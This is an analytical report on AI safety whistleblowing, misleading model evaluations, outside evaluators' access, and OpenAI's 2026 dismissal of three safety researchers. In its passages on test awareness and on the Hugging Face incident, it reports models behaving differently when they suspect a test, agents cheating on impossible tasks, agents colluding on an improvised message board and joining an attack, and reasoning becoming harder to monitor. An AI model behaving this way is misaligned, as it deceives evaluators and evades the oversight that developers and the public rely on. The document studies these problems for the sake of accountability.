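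New York's general law applies to every employer, so employees don't have to work out how much computation went into a model or whether their jobs count as assessing critical risks. Illinois goes further to encourage cautious employees, who may know that a test result is alarming without being sure they have read it correctly. This also leads to more unfounded reports, and based on the illustrative figures in the section on other industries, a small agency could end up finding fewer deceptions than before.

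Of the five approaches, only the European one provides for cases where the authority fails to act. Inaction is a serious possibility with AI because few officials can judge a developer's test results and some governments want their companies to beat foreign competitors. The Directive's deadline gives officials a reason to respond, because an employee they ignore may lawfully take the same evidence to a journalist.

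## When a model evaluation becomes misleading

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both forbid certain misleading statements, but a developer can mislead people with an accurate test score. Each score describes one version of a model, tested in one way. An employee who thinks an evaluation is misleading therefore has to find out whether the published score is correct and what other results the developer knew about.

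### What a score depends on

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by letting them attack simulated computer networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards for the test. With the safeguards on, the newer models would probably have refused many of the steps and scored much lower. Both scores would be correct, but the lower one would show what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and the higher one what someone could do after getting around its safeguards.

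Results also depend on elicitation, the tools the model can use, the time allowed, the number of attempts and the scoring. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending only on how METR treated cheating.

In an invented example, a developer gives a model 100 equally difficult cyberattack tasks. The model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt with a simple prompt and no tools, and a 20% chance with a better prompt and software for running code. The testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

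| Illustrative share of tasks solved | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no tools | 5% | 40% |
| Better prompt and tools | 20% | 89% |

All four figures are accurate. Suppose the developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than half the tasks, but its system card reports only the 5%. If the developer has also measured the 89%, leaving it out deceives readers, because real attackers can use tools and try again. Adding "in one attempt, without tools" would make the reported result more precise, but readers would still assume that the developer had no result above its threshold. Leaving out the 20% and 40% would matter little if the card gave the 89%.

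A developer can mislead readers by describing the 5% score as the most the model can do, even if it never ran the harder test and so has no high score to hide.

Which score is most relevant depends on the kind of misuse. A hacker can usually tell quickly whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying. Someone who asks a model how to make a pathogen may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right, so the score for a single attempt may be fairer. An engineer who reports a misleading score should explain why the omitted score is more relevant, not just that it is higher.

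### Five explanations for a reassuring result

If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer's tests suggested, there are five main explanations to consider.

| What happened | What the developer must have known for its statement to be deceptive | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers made a weak effort | That the effort was weak, although it presented the score as the model's limit | Test settings and hours spent, compared with the published description |
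| The testers deliberately made a weak effort | That better methods were available and the testers avoided them to keep the score down | Instructions to the testers, or an earlier test with a higher score |
| The developer supplied a different version | That the versions differed in a way likely to affect the result | Model identifiers in the evaluator's logs and the release records |
| The developer left out an unfavourable result | That the result existed and contradicted the impression it gave | A list of every test run, and drafts of the system card |
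| The model behaved differently because it suspected a test | That this was happening or likely, although it presented the behaviour as normal | Transcripts, and the staff's analysis of them |

Unintentionally weak testing can produce the same scores and test logs as deliberately weak testing. An engineer who knows only that her team spent two days on a test can report that the testing was weak. If she has also seen a manager's instruction to stop before anyone tried a better prompt, she has evidence of deception.

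Written assurances make this kind of deception easier to establish. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it answered a new "assurance checklist" from the evaluator METR. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The answers could have been false, but an employee can compare each specific statement with what she knows.

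### Meta's leaderboard entry

Swapping model versions is easier to prove than weak effort, because developers normally record which model they sent. The best-known public dispute about such a swap concerned a model's popularity, not its safety.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. It advertised the model's high score on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Maverick ranked second. But according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. The downloadable version, which LMArena added later, ranked 32nd, behind several older models.

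LMArena stated that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. It also changed its rules and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experimented "with all types of custom variants". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. But readers could not tell from the label that the score might not apply to the model they could download.

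Meta's staff must have known that the two versions differed, since they had made both. It is less clear that they meant to deceive anyone, because the company had disclosed the difference, though not where most people would see it.

Meta gained from a high score, but a developer whose model is tested for dangerous abilities usually gains from a low one. Unlike the cyberattack test in the first section's hypothetical case, a ranking for pleasant conversation has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not cover a repeat of the Llama case.

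### Late and missing system cards

Developers sometimes release a model without telling the public how they tested it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, Google's term for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

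A missing card is not in itself a false statement. These companies had all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, in which they promised to be publicly transparent about how they managed severe risks, except where that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. Breaking such a promise is deceptive only if the company never intended to keep it or later claimed to have kept it.

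The delay would be more serious if the company had said its tests were complete when they were not, or if it was withholding a bad result. An employee could check this by comparing the dates of the test runs with the release date. Hendrycks's statement about Grok 4, for example, would have been false if the tests had taken place only afterwards, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

SB 53 has made late publication simpler to report. Since January 2026, it has required a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the report is late, an employee can point to the two dates without having to argue about anyone's intentions.

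### Mistakes and omissions in Anthropic's risk reports

In its periodic risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its February 2026 report relied partly on a small staff survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence; it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The miscount made the published summary wrong, but showing that the summary was deceptive would require evidence that its writer knew the answer was missing.

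The February report also contained a more serious error. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors talked to Anthropic's models and rated their answers. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A setting meant only for employees had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

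The February report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic found the fault only in April, so the omission appears to be an honest mistake. It would not appear so if an engineer had warned a manager about the fault in January.

Anthropic disclosed the failure in August 2026, in its next risk report. It had also asked its model Mythos 5 to judge how honest the report was. According to iXBT, the model found the report mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the company had left out the most informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A company trying to hide something would not normally publish such criticism, which told readers that an incident was missing. But a developer controls the documents its own model sees, so such a review cannot replace an outside one.

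Another part of the August report is a closer case. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had committed to strengthening its security and monitoring before its AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the public version of the report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic gave METR a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was a factor just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

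In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

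The true figure is still uncertain. In its separate assessment of progress up to October, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

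Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it may have been an honest best guess. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter on its own. But the company left out its own doubt about an answer that would decide whether it had crossed its threshold. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, such an omission can make even a sincere opinion misleading.

None of this proves that Anthropic intended to deceive anyone. It invited METR to check the claim and gave METR the version that included the doubt. An investigator would need the drafts and their editors' comments to learn why the public wording was firmer. An employee would have needed to see both versions to have anything to report. One who had worked on both could have noticed the difference in August, almost three months before METR published its review.

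### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Developers must also interpret their results, and can do this in a way that suits them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

Sam Altman had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

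OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

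The Midas Project has a stronger argument that OpenAI broke its framework than that OpenAI deceived anyone. OpenAI explained its interpretation of the framework in the system card, so readers could see which safeguards it considered unnecessary and why. If that interpretation was wrong, OpenAI may have failed to follow its framework, and SB 53's good-faith exception does not excuse that failure.

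The best evidence would be what OpenAI's staff thought the framework meant before the model reached the "high" category. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity would look like an excuse if they had been planning to add the safeguards to any such model, but its account would be much more convincing if they had always understood the rule to require both conditions. Only people inside the company are likely to know which is true. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

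### Models that suspect a test

A developer can carefully test the right version of a model, publish every result and still give a false impression if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

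Readers need to know how often a model considered this possibility, because that can change what a clean result means. Considering it does not necessarily change the model's behavior. Suppose a model with the same 96% rate does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs.

- If suspicion makes no difference, all 1,000 runs count. With 95% confidence, the true rate of harmful behaviour in similar situations is below about 0.3%.
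- If suspicion always prevents harmful behaviour, only the other 40 runs are informative. The rate when the model does not suspect a test could then be as high as about 7%.

The developer could truthfully announce that it found no harmful behaviour in 1,000 runs. But if it knew about the 96% and left it out, it would have withheld the fact readers most need to interpret the result. Even the figure of 40 informative runs may be too high, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

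Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Such a warning is fair if the developer does not know how common it is. If its staff have already measured a high rate, the developer should publish the figure, because "may" would present a known problem as only a possibility.

Ignorance is becoming a less plausible excuse for a developer that has never looked for test awareness. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical study behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A careful developer that has read such findings would check its own transcripts before presenting a model's behaviour in tests as typical.

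### Legitimate reasons to withhold results

Developers have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could show criminals which questions to ask, and a list of failed safeguards could show them where to attack. Sharing such material only with outside reviewers is safer but still carries risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

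Trade secrets are a harder case, because the company profits from keeping them. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

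That argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost anything. Several questions help to tell legitimate withholding from suppression:

- Would the missing material change a reader's conclusion about the risk? If it would, the developer should publish at least the conclusion.
- Does the danger lie in the result or in the method? A developer can reveal that a model passed a bioweapons threshold without revealing how.
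- Can readers see that something is missing? A marked gap invites questions, whereas a rewritten sentence does not.
- Has an independent reader seen the full version and been free to say whether the redactions matter? For its METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts.
- Does the company treat good and bad results alike? If it publishes a type of score when the score is low and calls it a trade secret when it is high, it is probably suppressing results.

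Anthropic's redactions to the acceleration assessment do fairly well on these questions. METR published its main conclusions, told readers that it had relied on redacted evidence, and described what was missing where it could. But readers must still trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Zvi suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

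The firmer wording in Anthropic's own August report is harder to defend on these grounds. Anthropic could have told the public that the factor might already exceed two without revealing how to achieve it, and nothing in the public sentence showed that a qualification was missing.

Outsiders can answer most of these questions if a developer marks its redactions and lets an evaluator read the original. But they can rarely tell whether the developer treats good and bad results alike, because outsiders, unlike the engineers who ran the tests, do not see the results it chose not to publish.

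## Outside evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

An evaluator who works in a developer's offices can see results that the company never publishes and question the people who produced them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave outsiders this kind of access. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers on suspicion of leaking information to an outside researcher who had helped investigate the company. All three deny it. Either way, American law gives employees little guidance on what they may safely tell an evaluator.

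### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tests in which AI agents, copies of its models that work on tasks by themselves, tried to exploit software flaws. Many of the agents received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and started looking for ways to cheat. This led to the break-in at Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

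METR had no legal right to investigate. On 28 July it published a general call for outside investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wanted investigators to answer, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that answering all of them could take weeks or months.

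OpenAI agreed to something much smaller. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the scope caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, argued internally that METR would not get enough access, and OpenAI put him on the team that worked with METR. METR sent two of its own staff and contracted Ryan Greenblatt, who had publicly urged an investigation and was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

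The three investigators arrived on 29 July for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this left gaps. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimated that it then had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

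They could not question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate, so some of the questions METR had listed in July went unanswered. There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR could not rule out that these agents had lied.

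METR had to take OpenAI's word for some facts, such as that the transcripts were unredacted. It noticed no evidence that the company had altered them, but if the company had, an OpenAI engineer who knew could have told METR, which had little chance of discovering it on its own.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR stood by its findings, but admitted that it worried the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions.

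A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents. But METR had accepted worse terms before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

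### Who may publish, redact and delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information.

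Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this as the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier.

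OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements for "embedded" assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July and August | METR | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic must approve | Withhold approval |
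| Anthropic, second and third tiers | The evaluator | Require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise publicly without revealing what is missing |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The assessor | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, for METR, Anthropic can redact only material in narrow categories set in advance. This is much better than a right to remove anything non-public, because METR can check each redaction against those categories. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction if the finding is published after the model is released, although a right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one.

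The two companies also differ in what they have publicly told their staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design). It says it will generally try to share architecture too, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI later asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

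### How the dismissals happened

Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led a 2025 paper on reading a model's "chain of thought", the working notes it writes while solving a problem. The paper argued that these notes offered a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, and all three later worked at OpenAI.

By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak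 with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

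A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. It first announced the dismissals without naming anyone. The researchers posted a letter to the company's leadership on 8 October, and OpenAI named them in its reply the next day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

The two sides disagree about most of what matters:

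| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information; nobody lost a job for raising safety concerns | OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety |
| Contact with outsiders | They mishandled information outside established procedures | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company |
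| Signal | Its use was not approved, but was not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | The company gave repeated access as its reason; she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier |
| Explanation | A thorough investigation supported the decision | Nobody told them in writing what information they had mishandled |

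Wang says that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents. OpenAI's answer does not make clear what it did object to in her case. Korbak says the company told him he had breached trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". According to Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, OpenAI has also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

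The researchers' letter made three modest requests of OpenAI: to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed". Zvi, who was sympathetic to the researchers, observed that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He also accepted that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence against former employees.

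Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. That is believable, but it comes from one side of the dispute.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI had considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

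The members also complained about OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The reply did not mention that two employees had reportedly warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Companies are not legally required to answer such letters. Section 1001, the general law against lying to the federal government, covers statements to Congress only in limited settings, such as a committee's investigation, so it may not apply to a misleading reply.

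One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out independent evaluators. That has not happened so far. OpenAI's November agreements included METR, which had by then hired Greenblatt.

### What outsiders do not know

As with Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, outsiders cannot tell which of the two accounts is right without the company's records. OpenAI has not published what it thinks the researchers disclosed and has not publicly identified The Information's source. Outsiders also do not know who decided to dismiss the researchers, whether those people had the researchers' safety advocacy in mind, or what OpenAI had told staff in its policies about Signal and outside contacts.

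Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve, because neither side can use the chats with Greenblatt as evidence if they are gone. Such messages protect an employee from a hacker or a hostile employer, but they can also destroy the proof that she revealed nothing.

The concerns that the three have described publicly were about future model designs, the pace of AI development and how much METR would be able to see. None of these was an allegation that OpenAI had lied to an evaluator, so they also differ from the deception in the first section's invented case.

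### How the law would apply

If an employee had told Greenblatt about a worrying model design, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably not have protected the disclosure. The section covers reports to government agencies and certain people within the company, and Greenblatt was neither an official nor an OpenAI employee. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI had handed part of its own investigation to METR, so METR's team stood in for colleagues with authority to investigate. That argument is weak, because the statute refers to another *employee* and METR's report described the work as independent. It is even weaker for conversations about model designs, which were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

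A company's permission to speak with outside evaluators does not give its employees legal protection. OpenAI had authorised some contact between its staff and Greenblatt, and had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. If a conversation stayed within that permission, the employee broke no rule, and firing her for it would look suspicious. But the company could withdraw its permission at any time, and the law would not treat her conversation as a protected disclosure. The same is true of Anthropic's encouragement to speak freely with METR.

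The researchers deny leaking anything, so the stronger legal case would rest on what they said inside OpenAI. An executive with authority over Balesni is a recognised recipient for such a report, and a board member probably is too. The difficulty is the subject of the report, because no law forbids a developer to build a model that writes down less of its reasoning, or to give METR less access than a researcher thinks it needs. A report could still qualify if the employee reasonably believed that the company was breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow.

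SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Researchers who study how to monitor models could plausibly count as "covered employees", and a model that escapes its developer's control is one of the risks the Act lists. But a warning that a possible future design might make such an escape more likely is fairly general. An employee would have a better case if she could point to a particular trained model whose behaviour the company could no longer monitor.

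Wang might also argue that she was dismissed for political activity. She and more than a thousand others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code limit employers' control over their employees' political activities, which courts have read to include campaigning for a cause. Those sections would protect her signing of the petition but not any mishandling of information, and she would have to show that the petition was a reason for her dismissal.

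The phone searches raise a separate legal question, because California generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages. It does allow them to request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and a suspected leak of trade secrets could meet that condition. Whether the requests were lawful would also depend on what the investigators asked to see and how they used it. This assumes that Californian law covers the three, which depends partly on where they worked.

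If an employee made a protected report, a court would still have to decide why she lost her job. The California Supreme Court explained how in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this, and the company later fired him, citing poor performance. The court held that once Lawson showed that his report had contributed to his dismissal, the company had to prove that it would have fired him anyway, the same two-step burden as in *Murray v. UBS*. He did not have to prove that the company's stated reason was false.

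An employer can therefore have a genuine reason and still lose. In a case like the one at OpenAI, the most useful evidence would probably be how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. Suppose ten employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders, and the company fired only the three who had criticised its safety practices. It would struggle to prove that it would have fired them for the messages alone. If it had also fired the other seven, who had never mentioned safety, its explanation would be much more convincing. The Wall Street Journal reports that the security team interviewed others besides the three who were dismissed, so records for such a comparison may exist.

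The timing supports both sides. The dismissals followed months of advocacy by the researchers, but they came within weeks of a damaging press story, and companies investigate leaks. The lack of a written explanation would help the researchers, especially if OpenAI later gave reasons it had not mentioned at the time. OpenAI could answer that many of its staff had publicly voiced alarm about AI and kept their jobs.

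A court would reach these questions only if the employee had done something the law protects. An employer that fires someone because it honestly but wrongly believes she leaked a secret has usually not broken whistleblower law. Even if OpenAI dismissed the three purely for arguing about model designs, which it denies, a California court might find that section 1102.5 did not cover those arguments.

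### Company policies and staff surveys

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the *AI Safety Index*, published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. This finding predates SB 53, which has required large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel since January 2026. It is also narrow, because outsiders can use a published policy to check what a company has promised, but not whether employees believe the promise. OpenAI's policy was already public when the three researchers lost their jobs.

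Surveys could help show whether employees trust these policies, but the most widely quoted recent figure is weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers have stayed silent on safety concerns. The figure comes from a survey that a company called Movchan Agency published on its own blog. Mousicos describes the 82% as workers who had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and says 54% had done so more than once.

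The question therefore covers more than the headline does. Someone who once kept quiet about a chatbot's factual errors would count towards the 82%, as would someone who said nothing in a meeting but wrote to her manager afterwards. "AI workers" could also cover anyone from a researcher at a frontier developer to a salesperson at a start-up.

How the agency found its respondents matters more than how many there were. A random sample of only 100 people would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the 82% figure. But if the survey mainly attracted people who already felt silenced, a larger sample would not correct the result. There is also no comparable figure for other industries, where many people presumably keep quiet in meetings as well.

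About as many people cited fear of blacklisting (42%) as fear of losing equity (40%) as a reason not to speak up. If those percentages refer only to people who had stayed silent, they amount to about a third of all respondents. Laws against retaliation by an employer do little about blacklisting. Nearly a quarter also said that their company overstated what its AI could do, which may mislead customers and investors but is the opposite of hiding a dangerous capability.

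Other evidence supports the impression that staff are worried but does not measure their concern. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government, whose co-author said that the level of concern among AI companies' workers was "difficult to overstate". The petition that Wang signed had 1,386 signatures, which she guessed was 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. However, signing a public petition with many others is much safer than contradicting a manager about one test result.

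### Making evaluators a channel for reports

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work: control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The dismissed researchers asked for written rules. None of these proposals would by itself make it illegal to fire an employee for talking to an evaluator.

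A statute could add outside evaluators to the list of recipients to whom employees can report with legal protection. The best argument for this is that an evaluator that learns it has tested the wrong model can ask for the right one the same afternoon, while an attorney general's office may take months to find someone who understands the complaint. Legislators could limit the protection to evaluators the developer has already given access, and to information relevant to their assessment. Employees would then be correcting the record for people who already had permission to see much of it.

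The main security objection is that evaluators work with several competitors. A researcher who learns how one company trains its models could accidentally reveal this to another, or take a job there. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR's *Updates* records that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

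Evaluators can reduce these risks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. But these rules are written for information that arrives through an agreed route. An unexpected message from a worried engineer might contain secrets that nobody at METR had permission to receive. METR would therefore need a procedure for such messages before a law encouraged people to send them.

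Developers have discussed stricter precautions, according to Reuters. One is to have company employees observe the embedded evaluators as they work. That might prevent leaks, but it would discourage staff from saying anything their managers would dislike and make private interviews difficult. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. This would protect secrets and discourage candour less, though a small evaluation organisation might not have enough staff for separate teams.

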